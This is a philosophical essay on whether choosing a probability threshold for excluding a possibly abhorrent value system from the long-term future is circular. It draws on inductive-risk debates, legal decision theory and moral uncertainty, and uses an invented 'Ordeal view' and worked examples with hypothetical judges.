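# Circularity in setting thresholds for excluding value systems

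## What is a threshold for excluding a value system?

An exclusion threshold is how probable it must be that a value system is abhorrent before people refuse it a share of a common resource. A value system here is a set of basic views about what is good or right whose holders claim resources on its behalf. It is abhorrent if it is so bad that giving it a share would be wrong. The common resource is the long-term future, meaning all the matter, energy and space that humans and their successors could one day use, nearly all of which lies outside the solar system.

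Setting such a threshold means accepting some mistakes. People who insist on near-certainty before excluding a value system will fund a few that deserved refusal, while people who exclude on suspicion will shut out some that were harmless or even right. Which policy is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on inconclusive evidence, and many of them think that managing this risk requires relying on values. That is awkward here because the parties disagree about values.

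### Sharing out the long-term future

People with different moral views can often do better by making deals than by fighting. In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a lot about animal suffering, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Each makes a fairly small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

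*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research group Forethought, applies the idea to outer space. Suppose most people want a much improved version of ordinary human life, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get a future close to the best they can imagine. Such deals work because groups differ in which places they care about, how patient they are, or how they feel about risk. Sometimes the same resources can serve two views at once. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less hopeful about groups that always want more resources and have narrow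 purposes for them, because a compromise is then unlikely to give either group much more than it could get by keeping its own share.

There are two reasons to exclude some value systems from a bargain. The first is that a bargain only has to please the people who make it. Ord concedes that moral trade is not guaranteed to improve things, since a trade can make the world worse according to outsiders, or according to the correct moral view if there is one. He thinks such losses are very unlikely to outweigh the gains, provided that people of all views take part. The second reason is that bads may outweigh goods. Forethought points out that they do on many views. Some people give suffering more weight, some think that value has a ceiling but no comparable floor, and terrible things may turn out to take fewer resources to make than wonderful ones. The essay raises this about threats that somebody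 carries out, but the same arithmetic applies to a group that does terrible things because it values them. If a unit of resources spent on misery does a hundred times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, a 1% share is enough to outweigh everything the other 99% achieves.

Some people's values do point in that direction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an online essay, reports a survey of 1,084 people in several countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, between 11% and 14% of respondents agreed that if hell does not exist, people should create it to punish the evil with extreme suffering forever. In separate answers, these same respondents said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain and that it should last forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 19% and 25% gave all three answers. Agreeing with a survey statement takes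 little commitment, and presumably few of these people would create a hell if they could, but three consistent answers are hard to explain as careless reading.

Eternal punishment is too easy a case for most purposes, because so many readers will be certain about it. A more useful example is the Ordeal view, an invented view which holds that it is good to create minds and make them suffer so that they can overcome the suffering. Its adherents ask for 1% of the long-term future's resources to do this. They are sincere, threaten nobody, and would leave the other 99% alone.

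Most people will recoil from this view, but it resembles some respectable ones. People admire those who have come through war or illness and sometimes say that the struggle made them who they are, and parents knowingly bring children into lives that will contain pain. Someone could reasonably think that the Ordeal view is probably abhorrent without being sure. Trade does not obviously solve the problem either. The minds who would suffer do not exist yet, so they cannot take part in the negotiation. The other parties could offer the adherents something to give up the plan, but Ord warns that such offers reward bad behaviour: a person who thinks animals have no moral value might start eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop.

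### From two mistakes to a threshold

Let p be a judge's credence, or degree of belief, that the Ordeal view is abhorrent, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wrongful inclusion means giving a share to an abhorrent value system, and it causes a loss of L_in. Wrongful exclusion means refusing a share to a value system that is not abhorrent, and it causes a loss of L_ex. We assume for now that correct decisions cause no loss.

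If the judge includes the Ordeal view, this is a mistake only if the view is abhorrent, which has probability p. The expected cost of including (the cost multiplied by its probability) is therefore p × L_in. If the judge excludes it, this is a mistake only if the view is not abhorrent, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L_ex. Excluding has the lower expected cost when

p × L_in > (1 − p) × L_ex.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Call it r, the cost ratio, equal to L_in divided by L_ex, so that a high r means that wrongful inclusion is the worse mistake. Dividing both sides by L_ex gives p × r > 1 − p. Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + r) > 1, and therefore

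p > 1/(1 + r).

The right-hand side is the exclusion threshold, p*. If wrongful inclusion is ten times as bad as wrongful exclusion, p* is 1/11, or about 0.091. If the two are equally bad, p* is 0.5. If wrongful exclusion is ten times as bad, r is 0.1 and p* is about 0.909.

Three judges have read the same arguments about the Ordeal view, and each has a credence of 0.6. Ann thinks little on the other side compares with mass suffering, so she sets r at 10. Ben thinks the two mistakes are equally serious, so he sets r at 1. Cara worries most about majorities shutting out minorities they find repellent, so she sets r at 0.1. The table gives the expected losses, counting the loss from a wrongful exclusion as 1.

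| Judge | Cost ratio r | Threshold p* | Expected cost of including | Expected cost of excluding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0.091 | 6 | 0.4 | Exclude |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Exclude |
| Cara | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.06 | 0.4 | Include |

The Ordeal view loses by two votes to one, although all three judges have the same credence, 0.6, that it is abhorrent. At that credence the decision flips where r equals 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so a fairly modest change in his ratio could switch Ben's vote. For Cara to join the others without changing her ratio, she would have to move from odds of 3 to 2 that the view is abhorrent to odds of 10 to 1. That would take evidence almost seven times as likely if the view is abhorrent as if it is not, and it isn't obvious what evidence of that strength would look like for a moral claim.

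The formula comes from work on criminal trials. The American legal scholar John Kaplan published it in 1968, with conviction in the place of exclusion. As Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), sets out the derivation, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt times the cost of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the cost of convicting an innocent one. Ligertwood works two cases. If convicting the innocent is ten times as bad as acquitting the guilty, the jury needs a probability above 10/11, which might pass for proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the two are equally bad it needs only more than a half, roughly the "balance of probabilities" that civil courts use. These are Cara's threshold and Ben's. (Which ratio is right for criminal trials remains a matter of dispute.)

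Ann's threshold has no such precedent. Ligertwood describes how a jury might arrive at a similar one. A town has suffered a spate of burglaries, and the defendant has a bad record, no job and no family to support. The jury decides that letting a guilty man go would be far worse than convicting an innocent one, so it convicts on a slight probability of guilt. Ligertwood says the law has never allowed this. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, rules it out on principle. He argues that the threshold must always lie above one half because a false conviction punishes somebody who does not deserve it, while a false acquittal punishes nobody. That argument does not carry over to the Ordeal view, where either error has possible victims. Wrongful exclusion deprives the adherents of a future they were entitled to pursue, and wrongful inclusion leaves a great many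 minds in torment. Ann may be wrong about the ratio, but legal practice is not enough reason to dismiss her view.

The short formula counts only the losses from errors, as Kaplan's did, and so assumes that correct decisions carry none. Günther lists a series of critics, beginning with Laurence Tribe in 1971, who objected that a correct conviction and a correct acquittal may differ in value. Günther begins with a longer formula that assigns a value to all four outcomes of a trial, but that formula depends on only two differences. In the present case, these are how much worse it is to include a view than to exclude it if it is abhorrent (L_in), and how much worse it is to exclude it than to include it if it is not (L_ex). With L_in and L_ex defined this way, the short formula is unchanged. The critics' objection therefore affects the sizes of the two losses but not the form of the rule.

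Suppose the loss from including a value system grows in proportion to the share granted to its adherents, and the loss from excluding it grows in proportion to the share withheld. Giving the adherents half of what they ask for then has an expected loss equal to the average of the expected losses from full inclusion and full exclusion, which is never lower than the smaller of the two. A half share can do better only if the losses aren't proportional, for instance if the adherents would get most of what they want from the first tenth of their claim.

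The derivation requires numbers for the outcomes and comparisons between what different people stand to lose, as the course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* show. It does not require anyone to be a utilitarian. The algebra does not determine where the numbers should come from.

### Three senses of "neutral"

An obvious wish is for a cost ratio that does not favour either side, and "neutral" can mean at least three things here.

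A rule is neutral in content if people can state it without using the disputed values. For example, "Exclude whenever the credence is above one half" mentions neither suffering nor triumph over suffering. A rule that is neutral in content can still have unequal results. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political philosopher Alan Patten imagines a local authority that opens a field to any team sport residents want to play. Many want softball and only a few want cricket, so the cricketers never have enough players for a game, even though everyone has the same permission to use the field.

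A rule is neutral in effect if it tilts the outcome to neither side. A fair coin toss over the Ordeal view's 1% is an example if an even chance is the right baseline, but the choice of baseline is open to argument. Every grant to the adherents favours them if the baseline is that nobody owns anything, and every refusal disadvantages them if the baseline is equal shares. Patten defines neutrality of effects relative to "an appropriate baseline" and objects that almost every policy fails the test, including the basic liberties, which make life harder for unpopular ways of living. Defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effects only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

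A rule is neutral in justification if each side can accept it for reasons it already holds. Suppose adherents of the Ordeal view accept a threshold of 0.9 because it protects them, and their opponents accept it because they remember when their own views were unpopular. The coin toss fails this test, because someone who thinks the Ordeal view monstrous has no reason to accept an even chance of it. Patten uses the phrase "neutrality of justification" for a different requirement, that the state's basic reason for a policy should not involve judging the worth of anyone's conception of the good. Legislators could meet Patten's requirement by establishing the majority's church purely to strengthen the state's authority, and members of other churches might still have no reason to accept it.

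A juror can decide how bad it is to imprison an innocent person without an opinion on whether the defendant is guilty. It is much less clear that the two judgements can be made separately for the Ordeal view, because the beliefs about suffering that lead Ann to set r at 10 seem to be the same ones that would lead her to call the view abhorrent. Does deciding how much worse one mistake is than the other already assume the verdict in dispute? And is any starting value for r neutral, in any of the three senses?

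## Why does choosing a threshold require a value judgment?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't decide how sure to be without asking how bad the mistakes would be. Many scientists have hoped to avoid that question by establishing the facts and leaving others to judge what is good or bad. If people could avoid it, there would be no dispute over the cost ratio. Philosophers of science still debate Rudner's argument.

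### Rudner's argument

Earlier writers who thought that science involves values had usually pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study, or that scientists are human and have prejudices. Rudner found both points weak. A choice of problem comes before the scientific work starts, and a good scientist tries to suppress prejudices. He wanted to show that value judgments are part of the reasoning itself, and he argued roughly as follows:

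1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. The evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.

It follows that scientists make value judgments in their work as scientists, and not just as citizens or parents.

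Rudner's main example is a laboratory that wants to know whether a drug is free of a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient. A mistake could kill people, so the laboratory should be very confident before it accepts that the drug is safe. A factory checking a sample of machine-stamped belt buckles can accept that the lot is sound on much weaker evidence. Rudner gives no numbers, but the arithmetic of the exclusion threshold applies here too. If releasing a poisonous batch is 1,000 times as bad as destroying a harmless one, the laboratory should release the drug only if the probability that it is safe is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. If shipping a faulty lot of buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping a sound one, a probability above 0.8 is enough. A probability of 0.95 would be enough to ship the buckles but not to release the drug.

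Rudner thought the point applied well beyond quality control. Before the first atomic bomb test, the Manhattan Project's scientists had to satisfy themselves that the explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wanted to know what probability of safety they had required, why they hadn't required a higher one, and whether anyone had consciously asked the question.

Few people dispute that evidence is incomplete, so critics have mostly challenged the first and last steps of Rudner's argument. Some deny that scientists need to accept hypotheses at all. Others think he used "accept" in two senses, one to do with belief and the other with action.

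### The rats and the regulators

Carl Hempel named inductive risk in 1965. The debate then received little attention for decades, until Douglas revived and extended it in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Rudner had concentrated on how scientists accept or reject a conclusion. Douglas argues that scientists also risk error earlier, when they choose a method, record the data and interpret the results, and that they need values to weigh those risks too.

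Her example is research on dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals widespread in the environment. Toxicologists feed dioxin to rats for two years and compare their cancers with those of undosed rats. Some undosed rats get cancer anyway, so the researchers have to decide how big a difference to count as an effect of the chemical. They do this by choosing a significance level, which is the chance they will accept of a false positive, or reporting an effect when there is none. Missing a real effect is called a false negative.

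For a given experiment, researchers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose 10% of undosed rats develop liver tumours, a dose of dioxin raises this to 25%, and the researchers compare 50 dosed rats with 50 undosed ones. These rates are invented, and the table uses a standard approximation for a one-sided test.

| Significance level | Chance of a false alarm if dioxin does nothing | Chance of missing the real effect |
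|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 64% |
| 5% | 5% | 37% |
| 20% | 20% | 12% |

At the strict 1% level, the researchers would usually miss a chemical that more than doubles the cancer rate. At the lenient 20% level, they would wrongly flag one harmless chemical in five. False positives lead regulators to impose needless costs on industry, and false negatives lead them to leave people exposed to a carcinogen. The choice of level depends on how much each of those outcomes matters, which the rat data can't establish. Larger experiments would reduce both errors, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a single two-year study of 200 rats.

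Pathologists face the same problem when they classify tumours. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of dioxin in rats that became central to regulation. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the 1990 count, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists could not agree, so they voted and counted four votes as consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation afterwards. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will produce few false positives and probably several false negatives, and one who calls them all malignant will do the reverse. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally reduce the effect of this choice, but here it couldn't work completely, because rats on the two higher doses had visible liver damage and most of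 the borderline growths were in those rats.

Someone then has to interpret the count. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours. That dose may be safe, or 50 rats may be too few to reveal one extra cancer per hundred animals. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists set limits about a hundred times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

### Can scientists just report the probability?

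Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that has passed its tests and is therefore probably free of active virus. A physician wants to give it to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe, the physician gets bad advice, and if the scientist declares it unsafe, the veterinarian does. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. So the scientist should give both the same probability and let each decide.

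Rudner anticipated this reply and wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. Douglas argued in a later book that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that a scientist who treats it as accurate enough has judged that an error in it would not matter much. Attaching a probability to the estimate only raises the same question about the new probability, and so on without end.

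Jeffrey's defenders think that in practice the series soon ends. For example, confidence that dioxin causes cancer depends partly on how well pathologists read their slides. Researchers can put limits on that error by counting all borderline growths as malignant and then counting none of them. After a few such steps there is nothing further to estimate. On this view, the earlier judgments that worry Douglas add to the overall uncertainty, which the scientist then reports. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* also defends Jeffrey's reply, drawing on theories of rational belief.

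Rudner's objection seems weaker than it first looks, at least for credences, because people can be 60% confident of rain without having accepted any hypothesis about their own confidence. It has more force for published figures, since somebody has to decide when to stop checking them. Jeffrey acknowledged that his view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and doesn't look much like science as people know it. Physics textbooks, for example, print Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

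Scientists could also tell people which choice follows from each view of how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose seismologists put the chance of a serious earthquake this week at 5%. Without telling anyone to stay or leave, they can say that leaving makes sense for anyone who thinks being caught at home in an earthquake would be more than 19 times as bad as leaving for nothing, and let residents make that comparison themselves.

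Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, points out that scientists who are unsure don't have to give a probability either. They can make a weaker claim, such as "this outcome is consistent with everything we know" or "if you accept these error rates, this result follows". Douglas's argument works only if every such claim still carries a serious risk of error. Betz thinks this is plainly false, because a scientist can keep weakening a claim until it is about as certain as the claim that coal burns. His model is the guidance the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from poorly understood processes to quantities with a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

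This is a good answer to anyone who thinks scientists must always say yes or no, but advisers still have to choose a form of words that their audience can use. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argued that advisers cannot avoid value judgments, for deep-seated practical reasons that stem partly from the form in which they must communicate their results. A scientist's actual beliefs may fit none of the available categories. Suppose an expert on sea level must choose between giving a range in metres and giving only an order of magnitude. The range would help engineers design a sea wall but might make them overconfident, while the vaguer statement is safer but might lead them to build nothing. It is hard to see how the expert could choose responsibly without considering which misunderstanding would be worse. John (2015), in *The example of the IPCC does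 not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, disputes Betz's use of the climate panel.

The ideal of value-free science has lost support, though the debate continues. In *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, a survey for a forthcoming handbook, Elliott concludes that the ideal is very difficult to maintain in its traditional form, though philosophers might be able to defend a revised version.

### Believing and acting

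Isaac Levi made a different reply in 1960. He argued that Rudner confused the decision to believe a hypothesis with the decision to act on it. A chemist may be convinced that a batch of medicine is pure and still refuse to release it without another test, because patients would suffer if the conviction were wrong. The refusal depends on a value judgment that the conviction need not involve. Levi thought that scientists, as scientists, only have to decide what to believe. They must still choose how cautious to be, since a bolder enquirer will believe more truths and more falsehoods. In his view, that caution serves the search for truth and has nothing to do with anybody's welfare. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) examines Rudner's argument in light of this distinction.

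Douglas's strongest point against any such separation is that scientists have authority. When toxicologists announce that a dose of dioxin is safe, officials raise the limits and people breathe in more of it. Announcing a conclusion therefore has foreseeable effects, and she sees no reason to excuse scientists from the ordinary duty to consider them. That seems right about announcements, but Levi can still say that what the toxicologists privately believe is a separate matter. And a physicist whose errors would affect nobody outside the field has little need for moral values even when publishing. Douglas accepts that such research exists, although she thinks it is becoming rarer.

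### When the decision is to exclude

Levi's distinction does not remove the need for a value judgment here, because refusing the Ordeal view a share is an act, and he never denied that acting on an uncertain hypothesis takes values. A judge could come to believe that the view is abhorrent while caring only about the truth, but would still have to decide whether that belief was firm enough to justify depriving its adherents of 1% of the future.

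Jeffrey's advice is easier to follow. A panel of moral philosophers could report a credence of 0.6 that the Ordeal view is abhorrent. Ann, Ben and Cara already agree on 0.6 and differ only in their thresholds, so the report would not change their votes. Somebody still has to choose the threshold that 0.6 must exceed, and Rudner's argument applies to that person. The panel could add, like the seismologists, that exclusion makes sense for anyone whose cost ratio is above two thirds. That would be clear and honest advice, but the three judges would still disagree about whether the ratio is that high.

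Jeffrey could also assume something that is missing here. His physician and veterinarian have different patients and make separate decisions, so each can use a different threshold. Ann and Cara share one decision. Either the adherents get their 1% or they don't, and whichever threshold settles the matter will bind people who would have chosen another. (If every party first received a share of its own, each could decide separately whether to deal with the adherents. By then, though, somebody would have decided to include them.)

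Hedging doesn't help the judges much. "It is possible that the Ordeal view is abhorrent" is a very safe claim, but one could say the same of many value systems, probably including the reader's. Betz notes that claims about possibilities can still guide people who reason from the worst case, but this helps only if the parties agree on what the worst case is. Opponents of the Ordeal view will say it is a vast number of minds in torment, while its adherents may say it is a comfortable future in which nobody has anything to overcome.

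The judges could not avoid the issue by borrowing a familiar number. If they excluded only above 0.95 because 95% sounds scientific, they would be acting as if wrongful exclusion were 19 times as bad as wrongful inclusion, since a probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. Common significance levels have no special authority either. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's statement that there is "nothing sacred" about them and that they have become established without any rigid theoretical justification.

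This doesn't prove that the judges hold the values that their threshold implies, since they may never have thought about it. Betz raises a similar doubt about Rudner's argument: if a scientist settles an arbitrary choice by rolling a die, it isn't obvious which moral assumptions the scientist has made. So people can arrive at a threshold through habit or by chance, without making a value judgment, but they can't easily defend it. Anyone they exclude is entitled to ask why they set the threshold there and not somewhere else. Appealing to habit or chance is a poor answer when one mistake might mean mass suffering and the other might mean wronging a harmless minority. To give a good answer, they have to address how bad those mistakes are, or what people owe to one another when they might be making them.

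### When the hypothesis is about values too

So far exclusion looks like an especially difficult case of Rudner's problem, but it also differs in a more important way. In Rudner's example, chemists can determine whether a drug contains a lethal quantity of poison, and ethics is needed only to judge how bad a mistake would be. Even that judgment is easy. Rudner says that the consequences of a mistake would be exceedingly grave "by our moral standards", and he can take those standards for granted because nobody involved thinks it is good to poison patients.

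Hempel held that value judgments can neither support nor undermine a factual hypothesis, and Douglas agrees that wanting something to be true is no reason to think it is. A toxicologist who cares about public health has a reason to ask for less proof before restricting dioxin, but that concern doesn't make dioxin any more likely to cause cancer. A company's chemist and a health campaigner can therefore accept the same probability that it does and still disagree about where to set the threshold. Each can also check whether the other's preference about regulation has affected the count of tumours.

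Whether the Ordeal view is abhorrent also depends partly on facts: how intensely the new minds would suffer, how many would overcome it, and whether the survivors would be glad to have lived. Rudner's account applies unchanged to those questions. But suppose the parties learned that every mind would suffer terribly for ten years, that 95 in every 100 would overcome it, and that all of those 95 would say afterwards that it had been worth it. Ann could still find the plan abhorrent, because of the other five or because she thinks that nobody may do this to a person for the sake of a triumph, while the adherents could still think it splendid. More facts would not necessarily lead them to agree, because they disagree about how bad suffering is and what overcoming it is worth.

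Those are values, and here they count as evidence. If Ann argues that the Ordeal view is abhorrent because extreme suffering is terrible, she is giving a relevant reason, not engaging in wishful thinking. Douglas can tell the toxicologist to keep values out of the probability and use them only to weigh the consequences of error, but Ann can't follow that advice because without her values she would have almost nothing to base a probability on.

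The parties would also find it harder to recognise a mistake afterwards. If the laboratory releases a poisonous drug, patients die and the chemist who approved it will agree that something went wrong. Enough such cases can persuade people that their standard was too lax. If the adherents of the Ordeal view receive their share and do exactly what they promised, Ann will consider the result a catastrophe, while they will consider it a success. Ann and the adherents could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether including the adherents was a mistake.

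## Does pricing a wrongful inclusion assume that the value system is abhorrent?

Suppose Ivo, an adherent of the Ordeal view, learns that Ann has set the cost ratio at 10. He protests that she has rigged the vote by treating a share for his group as terrible in her calculation while people are still arguing about whether it would be.

Ivo could be making either a strong charge or a weak one. The strong charge is that any large L_in begs the question, because nobody can assign a large loss to inclusion without calling the view abhorrent. The weak charge is that the size of L_in comes from a moral view Ivo rejects. The weak charge could be true of Ann even if she has made no logical mistake, though she would have trouble defending her threshold to Ivo. The strong charge is wrong, at least against a judge who uses the formula honestly, but the weak charge is right and applies to Ben and Cara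 as much as to Ann.

### What a doubter can estimate

L_in is the loss from including the Ordeal view if the view is abhorrent. The probability that it is abhorrent enters the formula separately, as the credence p. For a judge who is certain that the view is harmless, p is 0 and the expected loss from inclusion is zero, however large L_in is. Ann, whose ratio is 10, would vote to include the view if her credence were 0.05, because the expected loss would be 0.5 from including it and 0.95 from excluding it. She couldn't vote that way if setting her ratio had required her to assume that the view is abhorrent.

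People often estimate how bad an outcome would be on assumptions they doubt. A defence lawyer who is convinced that her client is innocent can still say how bad it would be to free him if he were guilty. Ivo can do the same, partly in his own terms. Suppose again that 95 of every 100 minds would overcome their suffering and five would not. Ivo thinks the overcoming is what makes the suffering worthwhile, so he presumably counts the five as a loss. He can therefore work out that if he is wrong and overcoming redeems nothing, all 100 are in the position of those five, and the loss is twenty times the one he already admits.

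The definition of "abhorrent" guarantees that L_in is above zero for every value system, since it would be wrong to give an abhorrent one a share. A positive L_in therefore can't count against Ivo's value system in particular. The same reasoning applies to L_ex, and Ann can estimate it without conceding that Ivo is right.

Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, considers people who have studied the arguments against abortion and concluded that they fail. One of those arguments is that killing a fetus deprives it of a valuable future, just as killing an adult does. To reject it, people have to take a position on obscure questions, such as whether a fetus and the later child are the same individual, and they could easily be mistaken. Moller thinks they should therefore ask how likely it is that abortion is wrong, and how wrong it would be if so. They can answer the second question without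 accepting the argument, by looking at its conclusion, which is that abortion is about as bad as killing an innocent person.

Moller also gives a nonpolitical case. Frank, the dean of a medical school, must choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee are sure that plan B is permissible, but four of them think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Plan A would save Frank a little paperwork. Most of the committee sees nothing wrong with it, and Frank can reasonably think it is probably fine, but Moller argues that he would be wrong to choose it. In another case, Sally could conceive a severely disabled child now or wait a month and conceive a healthy one. She thinks it slightly more likely than not that conceiving now is permissible, because that particular child would otherwise never exist and so could have no complaint. She also knows that people who think it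 wrong mostly think it deeply wrong. She can use their estimate of how serious the wrong would be without sharing their belief that conceiving now is wrong.

This reasoning does not settle the dispute in Ann's favor. Moller says that people should also consider whether holding back carries its own moral risk, and that the difference between the two risks is what matters. Sally risks nothing morally by waiting a month. A legislator deciding whether to ban abortion has no such safe option, because allowing it might allow a grave wrong and banning it might impose enormous burdens on women for nothing. The judges of the Ordeal view are in the legislator's position. Either mistake would harm other people, so the judges can't decide by following "better safe than sorry".

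Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects this whole approach. She argues that if an act is in fact morally required, a person should do it, even taking their doubts into account. On her view, people should exclude the Ordeal view if it is abhorrent and include it if it is not, so they don't need a threshold. Her view would make Ann's ratio pointless, but not circular.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, answer objections of this kind with the case of a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give the human 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and half the vial would give either of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both theories,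 because it achieves 49 units out of a possible 50 on the first and 98 out of a possible 100 on the second. But giving it all to one patient carries an even chance of doing something extremely wrong, so splitting seems sensible. There therefore appears to be a second sense of "ought", which depends on what a person has reason to believe. The judges need guidance in that sense, because they have to vote before anyone has settled whether the Ordeal view is abhorrent.

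### If moral truths could not have been otherwise

A more technical objection to treating L_in as conditional starts from the view, held by many philosophers, that basic moral truths hold necessarily. If it is wrong to torture people for fun, for example, it could not have been right. So once the facts are fixed, the Ordeal view is either necessarily abhorrent or necessarily not abhorrent, and one half of the judge's calculation must describe an impossible situation. On a standard theory of conditionals, anything would be true in an impossible situation. If the view is in fact harmless, it is trivially true that including it would cause a loss of 2 if it were abhorrent, and just as true that the loss would be 200. L_in would then have no definite value.

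The usual reply is that the possibility concerns what the judge knows. Suppose an engineer adds up the loads on a bridge that can hold 900 tonnes and gets 880. If her sum is right, the total could not have been different, because arithmetic is necessary too. She can still ask what would happen if she had made a mistake and the true total were 980, and conclude that the bridge would fall down. Her worry is reasonable even if that total is impossible.

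MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that fundamental moral truths are necessary, but think people should be less than certain about the contested ones, because ethics is difficult and thoughtful people disagree about it. People are also overconfident about almost everything. In research on factual questions, those who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. We can't check moral beliefs this way, but there are indirect signs of overconfidence. For example, a person who is 99% sure of utilitarianism and gives it up a year later was probably too sure.

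Moral error doesn't depend on getting the facts wrong, either. Moller discusses John Newton, the author of "Amazing Grace", who captained a slave ship and later campaigned against the trade. Newton had seen how the traders treated the people they carried, including the rapes, and he was already religious while he was trading. He later changed his mind about the moral significance of things he had known for years, and wrote afterwards that custom, example and interest had blinded him. Ivo and Ann could each be making this kind of mistake.

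Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still make sense of moral mistakes. Moller mentions the option of treating them as conflicts between what people do and their own deepest values. The reply to the objection then still works, but the two sides may no longer be discussing the same thing. Ann would take "if the view is abhorrent" to mean "if it conflicts with my deepest values", while Ivo would take it to refer to his own, so they would be answering different questions when they estimated L_in.

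Even if there are moral facts, the engineer has an advantage over the judges, because she knows what follows if her sum is wrong, and everyone agrees that a collapsed bridge is bad. A judge can suppose that the Ordeal view is abhorrent without supposing any particular reason why. One possible reason is that nobody may create a person as raw material for a triumph, even a person who ends up glad to be alive. Another is that extreme suffering is so bad that almost nothing can make up for it. Inclusion could be far worse if the second reason is the true one than if the first is. To put a number on L_in, the judge has to decide how likely each reason is to be true, and that takes moral opinions.

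### Two or two hundred

Two more judges, Dina and Emil, agree that wrongful exclusion would be a loss of 10. They also agree that wrongful inclusion would be a loss of 2 if the Ordeal view is abhorrent only because it uses people as raw material, and a loss of 200 if it is abhorrent because extreme suffering outweighs almost everything. (This assumes that people can measure the stakes of different moral views on one scale, which is controversial.) They disagree only about how likely each reason is to be the right one if the view is abhorrent.

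| Judge | Weight on a cost of 2 | Weight on a cost of 200 | Average L_in | Cost ratio r | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 50% | 50% | 101 | 10.1 | 0.09 |
| Emil | 95% | 5% | 11.9 | 1.19 | 0.46 |

Emil's threshold is five times Dina's. If both have a credence of 0.3 that the view is abhorrent, Dina will vote to exclude it and Emil to include it. Their ratios are also close to Ann's and Ben's, so a disagreement of this sort could explain why Ann and Ben differ.

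Neither Dina nor Emil has assumed their conclusion, since Dina would include the view if her credence fell to 0.05 and Emil would exclude it if his rose to 0.6. They can agree on all the facts, and they do agree on how bad each mistake would be if a given moral view were true. But they differ in how seriously they take the idea that extreme suffering outweighs almost everything. Ivo thinks that idea is false, so he can fairly complain that Dina's low threshold depends on it.

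But Emil's threshold also depends on a contested moral view, even though that view suits Ivo. Emil gives the same idea a weight of only 5%, which someone who has thought hard about torture might find absurd.

The two judges also agreed too easily about L_ex. If the Ordeal view is not abhorrent, it might be a harmless eccentricity, or it might be correct, in which case a future without ordeals has lost one of the best things there could be. Ivo takes this possibility seriously and might put the average cost of wrongful exclusion at 1,000. Combined with Dina's L_in of 101, that gives a cost ratio of about 0.1 and a threshold of 0.91. The threshold has risen from 0.09 to 0.91 without anyone changing their mind about how likely the view is to be abhorrent.

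These difficulties disappear when all the risk is on one side. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a diner, Jane, who would enjoy the foie gras and the vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value but isn't sure. She should order the risotto, and she doesn't need to know how wrong the foie gras would be, because any degree of wrongness is enough to decide the matter. Excluding the Ordeal view is not as simple, because its adherents would lose 1% of the future.

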